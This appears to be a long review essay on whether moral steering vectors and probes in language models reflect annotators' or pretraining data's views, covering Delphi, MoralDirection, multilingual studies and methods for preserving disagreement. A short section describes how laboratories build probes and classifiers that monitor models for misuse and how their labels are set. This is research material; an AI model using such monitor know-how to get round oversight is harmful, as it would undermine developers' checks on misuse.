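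In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues steered a Mistral model between reasoning about duties and reasoning about consequences. Its answers to moral scenarios changed as expected, but its answers on two political tests did not. One of the tests was a German questionnaire that helps voters compare their views with the parties' positions.

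Steering towards emotions did change the answers to that questionnaire. Hollbeck and colleagues found that positive emotions moved the Mistral model's positions on individual policies to the left and negative ones moved them to the right, though the parties it matched best stayed much the same. If the common component of moral directions is partly emotional, which Reblitz-Richardson considers possible, a moral steering vector could influence policy answers through emotion. Checking only which party the model appears to support would not reveal this.

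Steering can also reduce a model's general ability. At the strengths Yu and colleagues used for their main results, steering along a foundation direction lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by at most 2.25 percentage points. At twice the highest of these strengths, one model's score fell by more than five points.

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) used steering to change how much a Llama model's verdicts depended on circumstances, such as whether the person in danger was a stranger or a relative. Scores on ETHICS and on tests of knowledge and language fell by one to three points. The drop on ETHICS is ambiguous, because changing the weight given to circumstances may move the model's answers away from the annotators' labels without making it less capable.

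Accuracy tests would miss many changes that users care about. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not thoroughly measure effects on toxicity, bias or refusals to answer. A company that steered its customer-service model towards care would need to know whether the model also approved refunds more often or explained the rules less often.

### What laboratories publish about their monitors

Leading laboratories publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI published its first Model Spec in 2024. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in 2023 and a much longer one in January 2026, which credits the philosopher Amanda Askell as its main author. These documents describe the values each company wants its models to have, but not the examples used to train a particular monitor.

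Some laboratories also run monitors on their models' internal activity. In January 2026 Google DeepMind described probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and said this research had informed monitors in its Gemini models. The same month, Anthropic described a system in which a probe checks every conversation for dangerous requests and passes suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier.

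These monitors look for misuse as the companies define it, so their labels are prescriptive. For example, for an earlier version of its system, from 2025, Anthropic wrote rules about permitted and forbidden content. Under these rules, a recipe for mustard is permitted but one for mustard gas is not. A language model then generated examples of both kinds to train the classifiers. The labels therefore depend mainly on the judgement of the people who wrote the rules and on how the model applied those rules.

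The public accounts explain these methods in some detail but give much less information about who checked the examples or settled borderline cases. A company's use of a probe isn't evidence that it trained the probe on ETHICS, Social Chemistry 101 or any other crowdsourced moral dataset. A probe for weapons recipes, for example, can work without any judgements about what counts as rude.

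## Whether the labellers' moral views carry over

To test whether annotators' views carry over into a direction, researchers would need to vary only the annotators. Two groups, such as religious and secular workers, would label the same texts, and the researchers would compute a direction from each set of labels using the same model, layer and method. If the directions differed, or produced different classifications of new texts, the labels would have to be the cause.

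No published study appears to have compared moral directions derived from different populations' labels for the same items. Balagopalan and colleagues came close when they trained classifiers on two sets of labels for the same items and got different predictions, but they varied the question they asked the workers and drew all the workers from the same population.

### What the missing experiment would measure

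With a difference of means, the direction changes whenever the groups' disagreements covary with the hidden states, so the main question is how much it changes. Suppose group A condemns half the texts, and group B condemns the same ones plus another 5% of all the texts. Suppose also that the average hidden state of the disputed texts is as far from the overall average as A's two class averages are from each other, but at right angles to A's direction. B's direction is then about 11 degrees from A's, with a cosine of 0.98. If the disputed texts make up 20% of all the texts, the angle is 39 degrees and the cosine is 0.78.

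In this example, B's direction is close to A's, with a cosine of 0.98, but it raises the disputed texts' scores by a fifth of the distance between A's two classes. That could push many of them over a monitor's threshold. Researchers should therefore compare how the two directions classify disputed texts, as well as measuring the angle between them.

Researchers who compare the directions from two groups of annotators would also need to rule out chance as the cause of any difference. They could pool the annotators, split them at random many times and see how far apart the resulting directions usually are. A stronger check would use labels from new members of each group. If group A's direction predicts the new A members' labels better than group B's direction does, and the reverse holds for B, the directions reflect something that members of each group have in common.

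Santy and colleagues recruited volunteers to rate 300 contested situations and received similar numbers of ratings from men and women, so a researcher could use these ratings to compute a direction for each sex. The relabelling of ETHICS in India is less promising because the Indian majority nearly always matched the published label, so directions computed from the two sets of labels would probably be very similar.

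### Delphi's answers to moral questionnaires

Without this experiment, the most detailed evidence comes from Delphi. Its makers trained the whole model on labels, so the annotators' views could affect it more than they could affect a direction computed from an unchanged model. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) gave Delphi three questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's morals.

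Delphi could only label a statement good, bad or neutral, so the researchers turned most questionnaire items into ten differently worded prompts. Each answer earned one point if it matched what a person with the relevant value would say, and half a point if it was neutral.

| Questionnaire | Strongest in Delphi's answers | Weakest in Delphi's answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Community, Autonomy and Divinity Scale** | Autonomy, or individual rights and freedoms | Community, ranked just below divinity |
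| **Moral Foundations Questionnaire** | Care and fairness | Loyalty |
| **Oxford Utilitarianism Scale** | Treating everyone's welfare as equally important (full marks) | Harming some people for the greater good (no agreement) |

Fraser and colleagues compared this profile with earlier research on people, which found that younger Americans rely mainly on autonomy and that liberals tend to value care and fairness above other moral foundations. Democrats are also more likely than Republicans to favour equal concern for everyone, and less likely to accept harm for the greater good. The researchers conclude that Delphi's morality resembles that of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, like most of the people who labelled its training data.

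Delphi's moral priorities resemble those of its labellers, but this is weak evidence that it inherited them, because many people who had no part in labelling its data have similar priorities. In a sample of 1,282 Norwegians reported in *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, fairness averaged 27.0 and care 26.7 on a scale from 6 to 36, followed by authority (22.0), loyalty (21.6) and purity (20.0). Delphi's answers also put care and fairness first and authority third. By this measure, Delphi resembles the Norwegians about as closely as it resembles its labellers.

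The labellers never took the questionnaires. Fraser and colleagues inferred the labellers' values from published averages for people of similar age and education, and their politics from studies of other Mechanical Turk workers. They also had no profile of Delphi from before its moral training. Delphi's makers built it from T5, a Google model already trained on a large amount of text, and some of the liberal tilt could have already been present in T5.

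Delphi's answers were also inconsistent in ways that make the profile less reliable:

- The idea that following a religious tradition makes an action right scored 3.5 out of 10, while the same idea about following scripture scored 10.
- Delphi rejected both the claim that an action "can never be wrong" if it conforms to society's traditions and the claim that it "may be wrong", although one of them must be true.
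- It approved of pulling a switch to divert a runaway streetcar from five workers to one, despite rejecting every questionnaire item that justified harm for the greater good.

Some of Delphi's answers contradicted the profile outright. People whose morals centre on autonomy usually tolerate acts that are disgusting but harm nobody, such as a family eating its dog after a car has killed it. Delphi labelled all five examples of this kind as wrong. It also labelled 11 of 16 merely odd acts as wrong, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. Human respondents aged 18 to 40 had rated these odd acts 0.2 on average, on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 4.

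The ketchup verdict probably has more to do with the labelling scheme than with anyone's moral views. Social Chemistry's "bad" label covered both rudeness and immorality, so Delphi can learn to confuse the two even if every worker knew the difference.

Changes made by Delphi's developers could also affect its verdicts. An early version answered "It's murder" to "Aborting a baby", and the version that Fraser and colleagues tested answered "It's acceptable". A questionnaire profile therefore describes only one version of the system. The best evidence that the labels affected Delphi is still that it predicted held-out labels more accurately than general-purpose models did, but a model can predict annotators' labels without acquiring their whole moral outlook.

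### MoralDirection and its retests

An early moral direction shows how closely a model's moral views can resemble those of people who had no part in producing the direction. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) computed a "MoralDirection" for BERT, a model trained mainly on English books and Wikipedia. They put verbs such as "steal" and "help" into questions like "Should I steal?", averaged the model's representations of the questions for each verb, and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these averages varied most.

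This direction accounted for a modest 25.6% of the variation between verbs, but the other main directions did not correlate well with human judgements. In an older model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, the top two directions accounted for 12.1% and 7.9%, and neither was clearly the moral one.

Schramowski and colleagues calculated the moral direction without using annotators' moral labels, although they chose verbs that earlier work had identified as positive, neutral or negative. They used people's ratings of conduct only to check the result. In one study, 29 students answered yes or no to 117 questions, and the share of yes answers to each question was its human score. Many questions added context to a verb, since "kill" and "kill time" call for different answers. A second study used Mechanical Turk workers. They found that the direction's scores correlated strongly with both groups' answers.

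BERT's moral direction gave having a gun a negative score, even for self-defence, which matched the students' answers. Those students had not labelled BERT's training data, so the match must have another explanation, such as similar attitudes in the books and articles BERT learned from. If they had labelled the data, the match could easily have been mistaken for evidence that BERT inherited their views.

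*Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022) repeated the procedure in five languages. The study machine-translated the verbs and questions, and tested one multilingual model, XLM-R, alongside a separate model for each language. The table shows how well the directions' scores correlated with the original Mechanical Turk ratings and with each other.

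| Language | Multilingual model and Turk ratings | Single-language model and Turk ratings | The two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English** | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| **Arabic** | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| **Czech** | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| **German** | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| **Chinese** | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

These correlations are high, but every language was compared with the same ratings. The 0.77 for Arabic means that the Arabic direction fits the Turk workers' judgements fairly well. It doesn't measure how well the direction fits Arabic speakers' judgements, because the earlier study did not collect ratings specifically from them, or from Czech speakers.

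The lower figures for Arabic and Czech could reflect different norms or poorer modelling of those languages. Hämmerl and colleagues favour the second explanation for Czech, because XLM-R was trained on only 4.4 gigabytes of Czech text and the Czech-only model, trained on 80 gigabytes, fitted the ratings better. For Arabic, they suspect that attitudes do differ and that XLM-R also captures them poorly.

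The scores also showed signs of English influence. The German and English scores had a correlation of 0.95 within the multilingual model, but only 0.89 between the two single-language models. For Chinese and English, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.91. Both comparisons used the same verbs and method, so the extra similarity probably came from the languages sharing one model.

A model may need further training after pretraining before a moral direction is easy to find, even if that training has no moral labels. When the researchers just averaged XLM-R's hidden states over the words in each question, the correlations with the Turk ratings ranged from −0.30 to 0.10. The high correlations appeared only after they had trained the model to classify the logical relationships between pairs of sentences, using pairs that people had labelled.

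### Translated labels and local texts

Later studies computed directions from moral datasets in several languages, but most of the datasets were translations that kept the original labels. When an American worker's scenario is translated into Swahili with Google Translate, it keeps that worker's verdict as its label. A direction computed from such translations shows how the model represents those verdicts in Swahili, but doesn't measure what Swahili speakers think.

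Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, translated three parts of ETHICS and four other English datasets into 15 languages. For each language they computed a difference of means, then tested whether it scored the better text higher in new pairs. Even with their smallest model, it did so more than 65% of the time in a language that made up 0.00007% of the model's training text. With a larger version, it did so more than 81% of the time in 10 of the 12 languages that version had been trained on.

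The directions varied with the mix of languages in pretraining. About 90% of Llama 2's training text was English. In its 7-billion-parameter chat version, the English direction differed from the others, which were more like one another. BLOOMZ's training text was more evenly mixed, with 30% English. Its English direction resembled those of most other well-represented languages, and the outliers were Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa, the four languages with the least text.

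This is almost the reverse of the missing experiment. The labels stayed fixed while the language and model changed, so the labellers cannot explain the differences. Poor translation might explain some of them, but both models received the same translations, and English was an outlier in only one model. Xu and colleagues left cultural differences for later work. Their results are evidence that pretraining affects the directions, but they do not show that the model holds different moral views in each language.

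Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Straight and Narrow*, avoided translation by taking words from separate English and Chinese dictionaries of moral foundations and having Gemini 3 Pro write pairs of sentences around them. In one English pair, a visitor to an animal shelter either volunteers or ignores the animals. The researchers who made the Chinese dictionary designed it to include concepts with no close English equivalent, such as filial piety. The Chinese texts therefore reflect Chinese researchers' choice of words, but Gemini wrote the sentences in both languages and no large group of people checked them.

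They used Llama 3.1 to train separate Chinese and English probes for the virtue and vice side of each foundation, then tested each probe in the other language. The Chinese probes did better on English than the English probes did on Chinese for care (by about 28 percentage points) and betrayal (29 points). The English probes transferred better for the virtues of sanctity (30 points) and respect for authority (22 points).

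Hu and colleagues interpret these gaps as cultural. They suggest, for example, that the Confucian idea of *ren*, or benevolence, makes the Chinese concept of care broader than the English one. A simpler possibility is that the two dictionaries cover different subjects. The Chinese one lists public demonstrations under defiance of authority, and it lists refusing bribes under loyalty, where an English speaker might expect fairness. A probe trained on protest marches could easily fail on English sentences about heresy even if Chinese and English speakers agreed about both.

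Two datasets in the same language can also disagree badly, as *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* found with two English ones. Hu and colleagues would need a similar comparison within each language to show how much of the gap they found comes from differences between Chinese and English morality. Their study suggests that whoever decides what counts as loyalty can influence a loyalty direction, but the texts changed along with the categories, so the study can't separate the two effects.

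The Norwegian study used local people's answers as a target for steering. It gave six models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in Norwegian and compared their answers with those of the 1,282 Norwegian respondents. Three models failed an attention check and gave nearly the same answer to every question, which happened to put their averages close to the human averages.

When a prompt told them to answer as a typical Norwegian, the other three models moved 44–77% closer to the Norwegian average, measured by a squared distance that accounts for variation in people's answers. The prompt contained no survey results, so the models may have learned something about Norwegian attitudes in pretraining. But the prompt also described the respondent as having a "moderate" moral outlook, and two of the models started with unusually high scores for both care and fairness, so any request for moderation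 might have lowered those scores. The researchers did not try a persona from another country for comparison.

Steering vectors worked less well. The researchers made each one from a single pair of sentences they had written, without using annotators' labels. In Gemma 4, a vector meant to raise loyalty raised it by 5.7 points but raised authority by 8.4. Reversing the vector to steer towards betrayal brought the model closer to the Norwegian average, reducing the distance from 5.42 to 1.87, mostly by lowering its scores for care and fairness. A model's scores can evidently move closer to a population's for reasons unrelated to that population's views.

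### The pretraining explanation

The main alternative explanation to inheritance from the labellers is that the model was already skewed before anyone supplied moral labels. Labels can't add a distinction that the model's hidden states lack. Yu and colleagues found separable directions for the moral foundations in models that had only been pretrained, so pretraining supplies at least some of the distinctions. Labels still affect which distinctions a researcher picks out and what the researcher calls them.

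The language of the prompt also matters. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) compared models' answers to a moral questionnaire in several languages and found that the English answers differed significantly from the others on several moral foundations. It concludes that models do not simply impose English norms everywhere. However, an answer that differs from the English one may still not reflect local views. Hämmerl and colleagues compared models' questionnaire answers with those of people from different countries, and concluded that the ways a model's answers vary between languages need not match how people's answers vary.

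In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested 11 general-purpose models on the 400 Social Chemistry rules that had 50 labels each. They got the backgrounds of the 100 workers who labelled these rules from the dataset's creators. Like the workers, the models estimated how many people would agree with each rule, on a five-step scale. The researchers then measured how many steps each model's answer was from the most common answer in each demographic group.

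Nine of the models came closest to workers under 30, and the other two to workers in their thirties. Eight came closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, and three to those earning less than $30,000. All 11 were closest to people who had never married and to people without children.

Group size may explain some of this pattern, because chance has less effect on a large group's most common answer. Never-married workers outnumbered the others by 56 to 44, and childless workers outnumbered those with children by 64 to 36. Size cannot explain the results for age and income, since only 26 workers were under 30 and only 15 were in the $75,000 to $100,000 band. But Galarnyk and colleagues name the closest group for each model without reporting how much closer it was than the next, so the differences could be small.

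The models also agreed with one another more than the workers did. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, the models scored between 0.11 and 0.16, depending on the prompt, and the workers scored −0.03. Galarnyk and colleagues suggest that models may leave out minority perceptions. This is plausible, but the workers' score is a problem for the rest of the study. If workers agreed no better than chance about which rules are popular, a group's most common answer is little evidence of how popular a particular rule is. A model may be closest to young workers only because both tend to choose the same point on the scale.

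These results fit the pretraining explanation but don't establish it. All 11 models had further training after pretraining. Companies often use people's ratings at that stage to decide which answers to reward, and those raters could have introduced the skew. The question was also about other people's opinions, so a model could accurately predict that most Americans accept a rule even if the judgements it gives when asked directly conflict with that rule.

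Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, mostly used models without such later training. For the countries and topics in two international surveys, they compared the probability a model gave to a sentence such as "In the United States abortion is always justifiable" with the probability it gave to the same sentence with "never" in place of "always". The models' scores varied much less than the survey answers did. On the World Values Survey topics, the variance was 0.075 for people and between 0.004 and 0.021 for the models.

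This suggests that pretraining alone can make a model understate moral differences between countries. The evidence is weak for current models, because the largest model tested had 774 million parameters. Probabilities and survey answers are also different kinds of measurement, so their variances are only roughly comparable. Mohammadi and colleagues replaced missing survey answers with 0 on a scale that starts at 1. Countries where many people declined to answer would therefore look stricter than they are, which could exaggerate the differences between countries in the survey data.

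The table sorts the evidence by the explanation it supports.

| Explanation | Findings | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Labels** | Delphi predicts its annotators' held-out labels well, and its questionnaire profile resembles theirs | No profile of the model before moral training; other populations have similar profiles |
| **Pretraining** | Schramowski and colleagues found a direction without moral labels; Xu and colleagues found that directions with identical labels vary with the mix of training languages; Yu and colleagues found separate foundations in pretrained models | Pretraining affects the directions, but this does not rule out a further effect of labels |
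| **Cannot tell** | Galarnyk and colleagues' closest groups; Hu and colleagues' gaps between Chinese and English; the Norwegian persona | More than one possible cause changed, or the models had already been through later training |

The evidence for an effect of pretraining is stronger, partly because it is easier to collect. Researchers can compare two models using one set of labels, but to compare two groups of labellers, they have to pay both to judge the same texts.

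The two explanations also overlap. Social Chemistry, ETHICS and Scruples have been online for years, as have many of the Reddit threads behind them, so newer models may well have been pretrained on them. An AITA user's verdict could then affect a direction through both the model's hidden states and the label.

A fuller experiment would vary both the labellers and the model. American and Japanese workers could label the same scenarios, and researchers could compute a direction from each set of labels in a model trained mainly on English and in one trained mainly on Japanese. They could then compare how the four directions classify new scenarios. Angles between directions from different models would be meaningless, because the models' hidden states have different axes. If the classifications varied with the workers' nationality in both models, that would be evidence that the labellers' moral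 views carry over. If they varied with the model regardless of who had supplied the labels, recruiting different annotators would do little to change them.

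## Ways to keep more than one moral view

The makers of a moral dataset often collect several people's opinions about an item, then lose most of them by taking a vote, dropping disputed items or publishing a single label. Researchers have proposed ways to preserve differing opinions in datasets, moral directions and language models. They have tested few of these methods on moral judgements, so much of the evidence comes from related tasks such as rating politeness or toxic comments.

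### Publishing who gave which label

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) measured how well a majority vote represents the annotators who voted. It compared each annotator's labels with the majority's on eight yes-or-no tasks about hate speech, sentiment and emotions. For disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) below 0.3 with the majority. For sentiment, about a third of the 1,481 annotators had very low agreement with the majority. Each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority, so agreement with the other annotators was probably lower.

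Some of these people may have been careless. The differences between groups were small. On sentiment, the average kappa was 0.42 for white annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators, and the spread within each group was about five times that gap. The gap was statistically significant, but the test appears to include 2,390 annotators when the dataset has 1,481, so the evidence may be weaker than it looks. There was no significant difference between men and women or between liberals and conservatives.

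Prabhakaran and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail at which a dataset's makers can publish labels. For the rule about running a blender at 5am, they could publish:

- the majority label, "bad";
- the share of votes, 80% "bad" and 20% "OK";
- each anonymous worker's label, which might show that the dissenter also tolerates loud music and barking dogs;
- each worker's label and background, which might show that the dissenter is 24 and lives in a city.

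They recommend sharing the information at the most detailed level that researchers responsibly can. Anyone could then compute a separate direction for each group of workers, which a test of inheritance requires.

The main drawbacks of publishing annotators' backgrounds alongside their labels are the risk to privacy and the expense. A worker's answers to hundreds of moral questions can reveal their views on religion, sex and abortion, even if the worker isn't named. Denton and colleagues suggest publishing at least summary figures on annotators' backgrounds, which is safer but doesn't show which background goes with which label. A promise to release profiles may not be enough. Hoover and colleagues described releasing the profiles of the students who labelled the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, but *Learning Moral Diversity* did not have access to them. MFTCXplain has detailed records, but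 of only five people.

D3CODE's eight-region design needed at least 24 ratings per comment. With 24 ratings per rule, the budget for labelling each of Social Chemistry's 292,000 rules once would cover about 12,000 rules.

Recruiting by region is only one way to seek different views. Denton and colleagues advise considering which communities a system will affect most, and accept that there is no single correct pool of labellers. They also warn that relevant experience doesn't always follow demographic lines. In one study they cite, feminist and anti-racist activists, distinguished by their activism rather than their age or sex, supplied useful hate-speech labels. Researchers could also recruit by measured values, for example by giving applicants a moral foundations questionnaire and accepting equal numbers of people who care a lot about authority and people who care little about it. This would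 cost more because they would have to screen many people they didn't hire.

### Training on the spread of labels

If four of five workers call the blender "bad", ordinary training tells a classifier that the answer is "bad" with 100% probability. Soft-label training sets the target at 80% "bad" and 20% "OK". If the classifier gives "bad" a probability of q, its penalty is:

−0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q)

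The penalty is smallest when q is 0.8, so the classifier does best by reproducing the workers' disagreement. If the classifier is trained on the majority label instead, the penalty keeps falling as q rises to 1.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared the two methods on three datasets. They left a pretrained model unchanged and trained a small classifier on its output, much like a probe. The table shows how far the classifier's predicted spread of labels was from the annotators', measured by KL divergence (0 is a perfect match).

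| Task | Labels per item | Trained on majority label | Trained on spread | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whether one sentence follows from another** | 100 | 0.367 | 0.319 | 13% |
| **Politeness** | 6.7 | 0.430 | 0.361 | 16% |
| **Ambiguous images** | 50 | 0.596 | 0.406 | 32% |

Singh and colleagues report an average improvement of 32%, but that figure covers only images. The average across all three tasks is about 20%. Accuracy against the majority label rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the first task and hardly changed on the others. Politeness is the closest of the three to a moral judgement, so a developer might expect a modest gain without losing accuracy, if somebody has paid for several labels per item.

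The spread of ratings shows how many people disagree but not who they are. An 80–20 split looks the same whether the dissenters are scattered at random or all belong to one group, such as night-shift workers. A direction computed from average ratings has the same limitation.

### Predicting each annotator

A more ambitious approach is to predict how each annotator would label a text. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes the obvious method, training one classifier per annotator, but warns that the training time can become prohibitive. *Learning Moral Diversity* reduces this time by sharing most of the model across annotators. It uses the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus and counts 23 annotators in it, whereas Hoover and colleagues described 13.

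A shared language model first turns each tweet into a list of numbers, z. A final layer then scores the possible labels for annotator a:

scores = Wₐz + bₐ

Here Wₐ holds the weights learned for that annotator, and bₐ holds one constant for each label. For each moral foundation, the labels are virtue, vice and absent. Each label's weights form a direction, so the method in effect learns separate directions for each annotator in a shared space. A simpler version uses the same weights for everyone and lets only the constants differ. It can account for an annotator who uses "vice" more often than others, but not for one who sees vice in different tweets.

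A standard model had an F1 score of 62.6 out of 100 at predicting individual labels. The simpler version scored 66.8 and the fuller one 72.8. The fuller version improved most on authority and purity, and less on care and fairness, where the annotators had agreed more.

Part of this improvement has little to do with moral outlook. When the researchers replaced the learned constants with a count of how often each annotator used each label, the simpler version did about as well. Many of the annotators also had no tweets in common, so their weights may partly reflect the topics they were given. The fuller version also had a drawback, because its predictions, averaged over all 23 annotators, matched the combined labels considerably less well than a standard model's did.

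Predicting what somebody will think of a new dispute is harder still. Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, used 210,000 verdicts from 13,000 AITA users. Their models represented each user mainly through the user's other comments. Accuracy reached 86% when the training data included other people's verdicts on the same post, and was just as high for users who did not appear in the training data. On new posts it fell to between 67% and 70%, below the 71% that would come from always guessing that the poster was not at fault.

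The models had apparently learned how the forum judged each post rather than how each user judges. Newer language models might do better, but a monitor meant to represent different people needs to pass this test, because most of the texts it scores will be new. Models that pass the test could also be misused. Plepi and colleagues warn that others could use such methods to profile people's views on social norms, which could lead to discrimination.

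### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the user of a classifier decide whose judgements count. The user specifies the makeup of a 12-person jury, such as six women and six men, with three jurors from each of four racial groups. The system picks matching annotators from the dataset, predicts how each would rate a new text, and averages the 12 ratings. It repeats this with 100 juries of the same makeup and takes the median result.

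Online moderators tested the system by designing juries to judge whether comments were toxic. Among the 16 moderators whose juries could be analysed, the share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times that among the original annotators. On average, the juries changed 13.6% of decisions compared with a standard classifier. The changes tended to affect divisive comments, on which two randomly chosen annotators disagreed 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the rest. The average error in predicting the chosen jurors' ratings fell from 1.05 to 0.62 points on the toxicity scale.

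Any jury would produce some of these results. The standard classifier gives one score for everybody, so a model that predicts each person's judgement should be more accurate for individuals whatever their race or sex. The jury system also uses a different model from the standard classifier, which may account for some of the changed decisions. Running the jury system with jurors drawn at random from the dataset would show how many decisions changed because of the moderators' choices.

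A jury also needs enough annotators from each group. Social Chemistry 101 had about ten Black workers, so a developer could not fill 12 seats with Black jurors, and two or three people with unusual views could change the result in a smaller group.

Researchers can make the same choice for a direction. In the earlier invented example, group B, a fifth of the annotators, condemns disrespect as well as harm. Weighting the two groups by headcount gave disrespect one-ninth the weight of harm. If a researcher weights the groups equally instead, the direction is (0.1875, 0.0625), and disrespect has a third of the weight of harm. Someone has to decide that group B's view deserves half the total weight, but nobody has to recruit more of its members.

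### Steering towards different countries

A developer can also steer a finished model towards the answers of a particular population. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) uses the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, trust and abortion. Researchers often map the survey's results on two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival and security to self-expression.

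Dang and colleagues had a language model write 600 dilemmas based on ten of the survey's questions. In one, a company considers replacing religious holidays with days off that staff can choose. For each axis, they used half of the dilemmas and subtracted the mean hidden state for one choice from the mean for the other. They then steered three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and placed them on the map according to their choices in the other half.

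The researchers used the same vector for every country, so the survey's respondents do not influence the direction itself. The researchers used the respondents' answers to set the target for choosing the steering strength, and also included them in a detailed prompt describing a typical person from the country. The table gives each model's distance from two countries' positions on the map, where lower is better.

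| Target and model | Unsteered | Detailed prompt | Prompt and vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **India, Qwen** | 3.59 | 2.40 | 0.63 |
| **India, Gemma** | 3.66 | 2.55 | 0.75 |
| **India, Llama** | 2.45 | 2.20 | 1.86 |
| **Denmark, Qwen** | 2.08 | 2.03 | 0.48 |
| **Denmark, Gemma** | 2.14 | 1.19 | 1.63 |
| **Denmark, Llama** | 1.71 | 1.68 | 1.30 |

Adding the vector usually helped a lot, but Llama barely changed, and Gemma ended up further from Denmark than with the prompt alone. The prompt also stated the country's typical answers to the ten questions behind the dilemmas. A model could therefore get closer partly by following instructions, and these results don't show how it would behave on subjects the prompt left out.

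The two axes were also hard to separate. With the vector alone, moving a model one unit along the intended axis also moved it 0.72 to 0.81 units along the other. Dang and colleagues note that the axes are correlated across real countries too. But a developer would still have trouble matching a country such as Russia, which is towards the secular end of one axis and the survival end of the other in the survey. Steering with both the prompt and the vector also lowered scores on a general knowledge test, from 60.8% to 53.6% for Gemma and by one to three points for the other models.

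It is also uncertain how well the dilemmas measure the survey's values. When 65 people in Vietnam answered both, their survey answers were significantly related to their dilemma choices for six of the ten questions. For one of those six, about trust, the relationship was in the opposite direction from the other five.

### Reversing a preference between two values

Some moral disagreements are about which value should take priority. *Geometry of Values* (Agarwal and Choudhury, 2026) studies conflicts between honesty, justice and autonomy. In one of its dilemmas, a teenager learns that a younger sibling has been lying about homework and must decide whether to tell their parents. Agarwal and Choudhury trained small Llama models to always put one value first, then tried to reverse that preference without training on the opposite answers.

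They worked with the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of its hidden states. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ₁ for the weights after training, the task vector is:

Δ = θ₁ − θ₀

Δ is the change that training made to the model. Subtracting it from the original model produced gibberish instead of the opposite preference, because training had also taught the model to answer in the required format, and the subtraction damaged that ability as well.

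Agarwal and Choudhury therefore separated the preference from the ability to follow the format. They averaged the task vectors of two models trained on a different conflict, one preferring justice to autonomy and the other the reverse. The opposite preferences should largely have cancelled, leaving the ability to follow the format. They removed this format component from Δ, subtracted what was left and added the format component back.

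With this method, the larger model, with 3 billion parameters, kept at least 97% of the accuracy of a model trained directly on the reversed preference, except for honesty against justice in Hindi, where it kept 85%. The smaller model kept at least 80%. But the method needs a pair of models with opposite preferences before it can reverse a third, so for a single reversal, a developer could more easily swap the labels and train again.

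The researchers tried to build a model that put honesty above autonomy by combining one that put honesty above justice with one that put justice above autonomy, but the combined model's choices were close to guessing. The preference vectors were almost at right angles, so adding them did not produce the new preference. A developer who wanted a whole ranking of values would need to train each pair separately.

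GPT-4o wrote the dilemmas and the researchers decided which value should take priority, so these preferences weren't collected from any population. Few people would put honesty above justice every time, so the method switches between two simple policies rather than two groups' moral views.

### Judgements without human labels

A researcher might try to avoid the problems with annotators by doing without them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* searches for the labels that are most coherent according to a pretrained model. The search begins with a few random labels and adds or changes them one at a time. It usually keeps a change only if the labels become easier for the model to predict from one another and don't contradict one another. For example, once "kicking a cat" and "leaving a dog in a hot car" are labelled "wrong", the model will give "wrong" a higher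 probability than "fine" for "starving a hamster".

The study used four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and samples from ETHICS and Commonsense Norm Bank, the collection behind Delphi. On Norm Bank, the method matched at least 81% of the human labels with every model, more than the chat versions of the same models did. On everyday scenarios from ETHICS, the smaller Llama model improved from 65% to 86%, and Mistral from 67% to 96%. On the pleasantness rankings, those two models reached only 60%.

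The study also tested whether models affirm human rights equally for 213 groups of people. The method's error rate was 4.1%, compared with 9.9% for chat models and 12.0% for pretrained models. But the test includes statements about the world as it is. For example, it counts a model as biased if it denies that people from North Korea have the right to leave any country, though the denial could accurately describe their situation. Adding "should" to the statements lowered the error rate for every model.

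These scores measure agreement with the annotators the method was supposed to replace. A high score means the model can recover American crowdworkers' judgements without being given their labels. This fits the pretraining explanation, though the models may have already seen the datasets. Scoring the results against labels from Japan or Nigeria would help show whether the method recovers widely shared moral views or mainly those of the people who write most of the English text online.

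The method is also badly suited to preserving disagreement, because it searches for a single coherent set of labels. If a model has learned two moral traditions from its training text, the search is likely to select the one that makes the labels easier to predict. The method removes the annotators' influence and gives more influence to the people who wrote the training text, about whom even less is known.

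### Objections and replies

Critics of these remedies can point out that people in the same demographic group don't all share the same views. Gordon and colleagues reply that their system models individuals, so two Black women on a jury can disagree. This only partly answers the objection, because users still choose jurors by race and sex, which may be poor guides to moral views.

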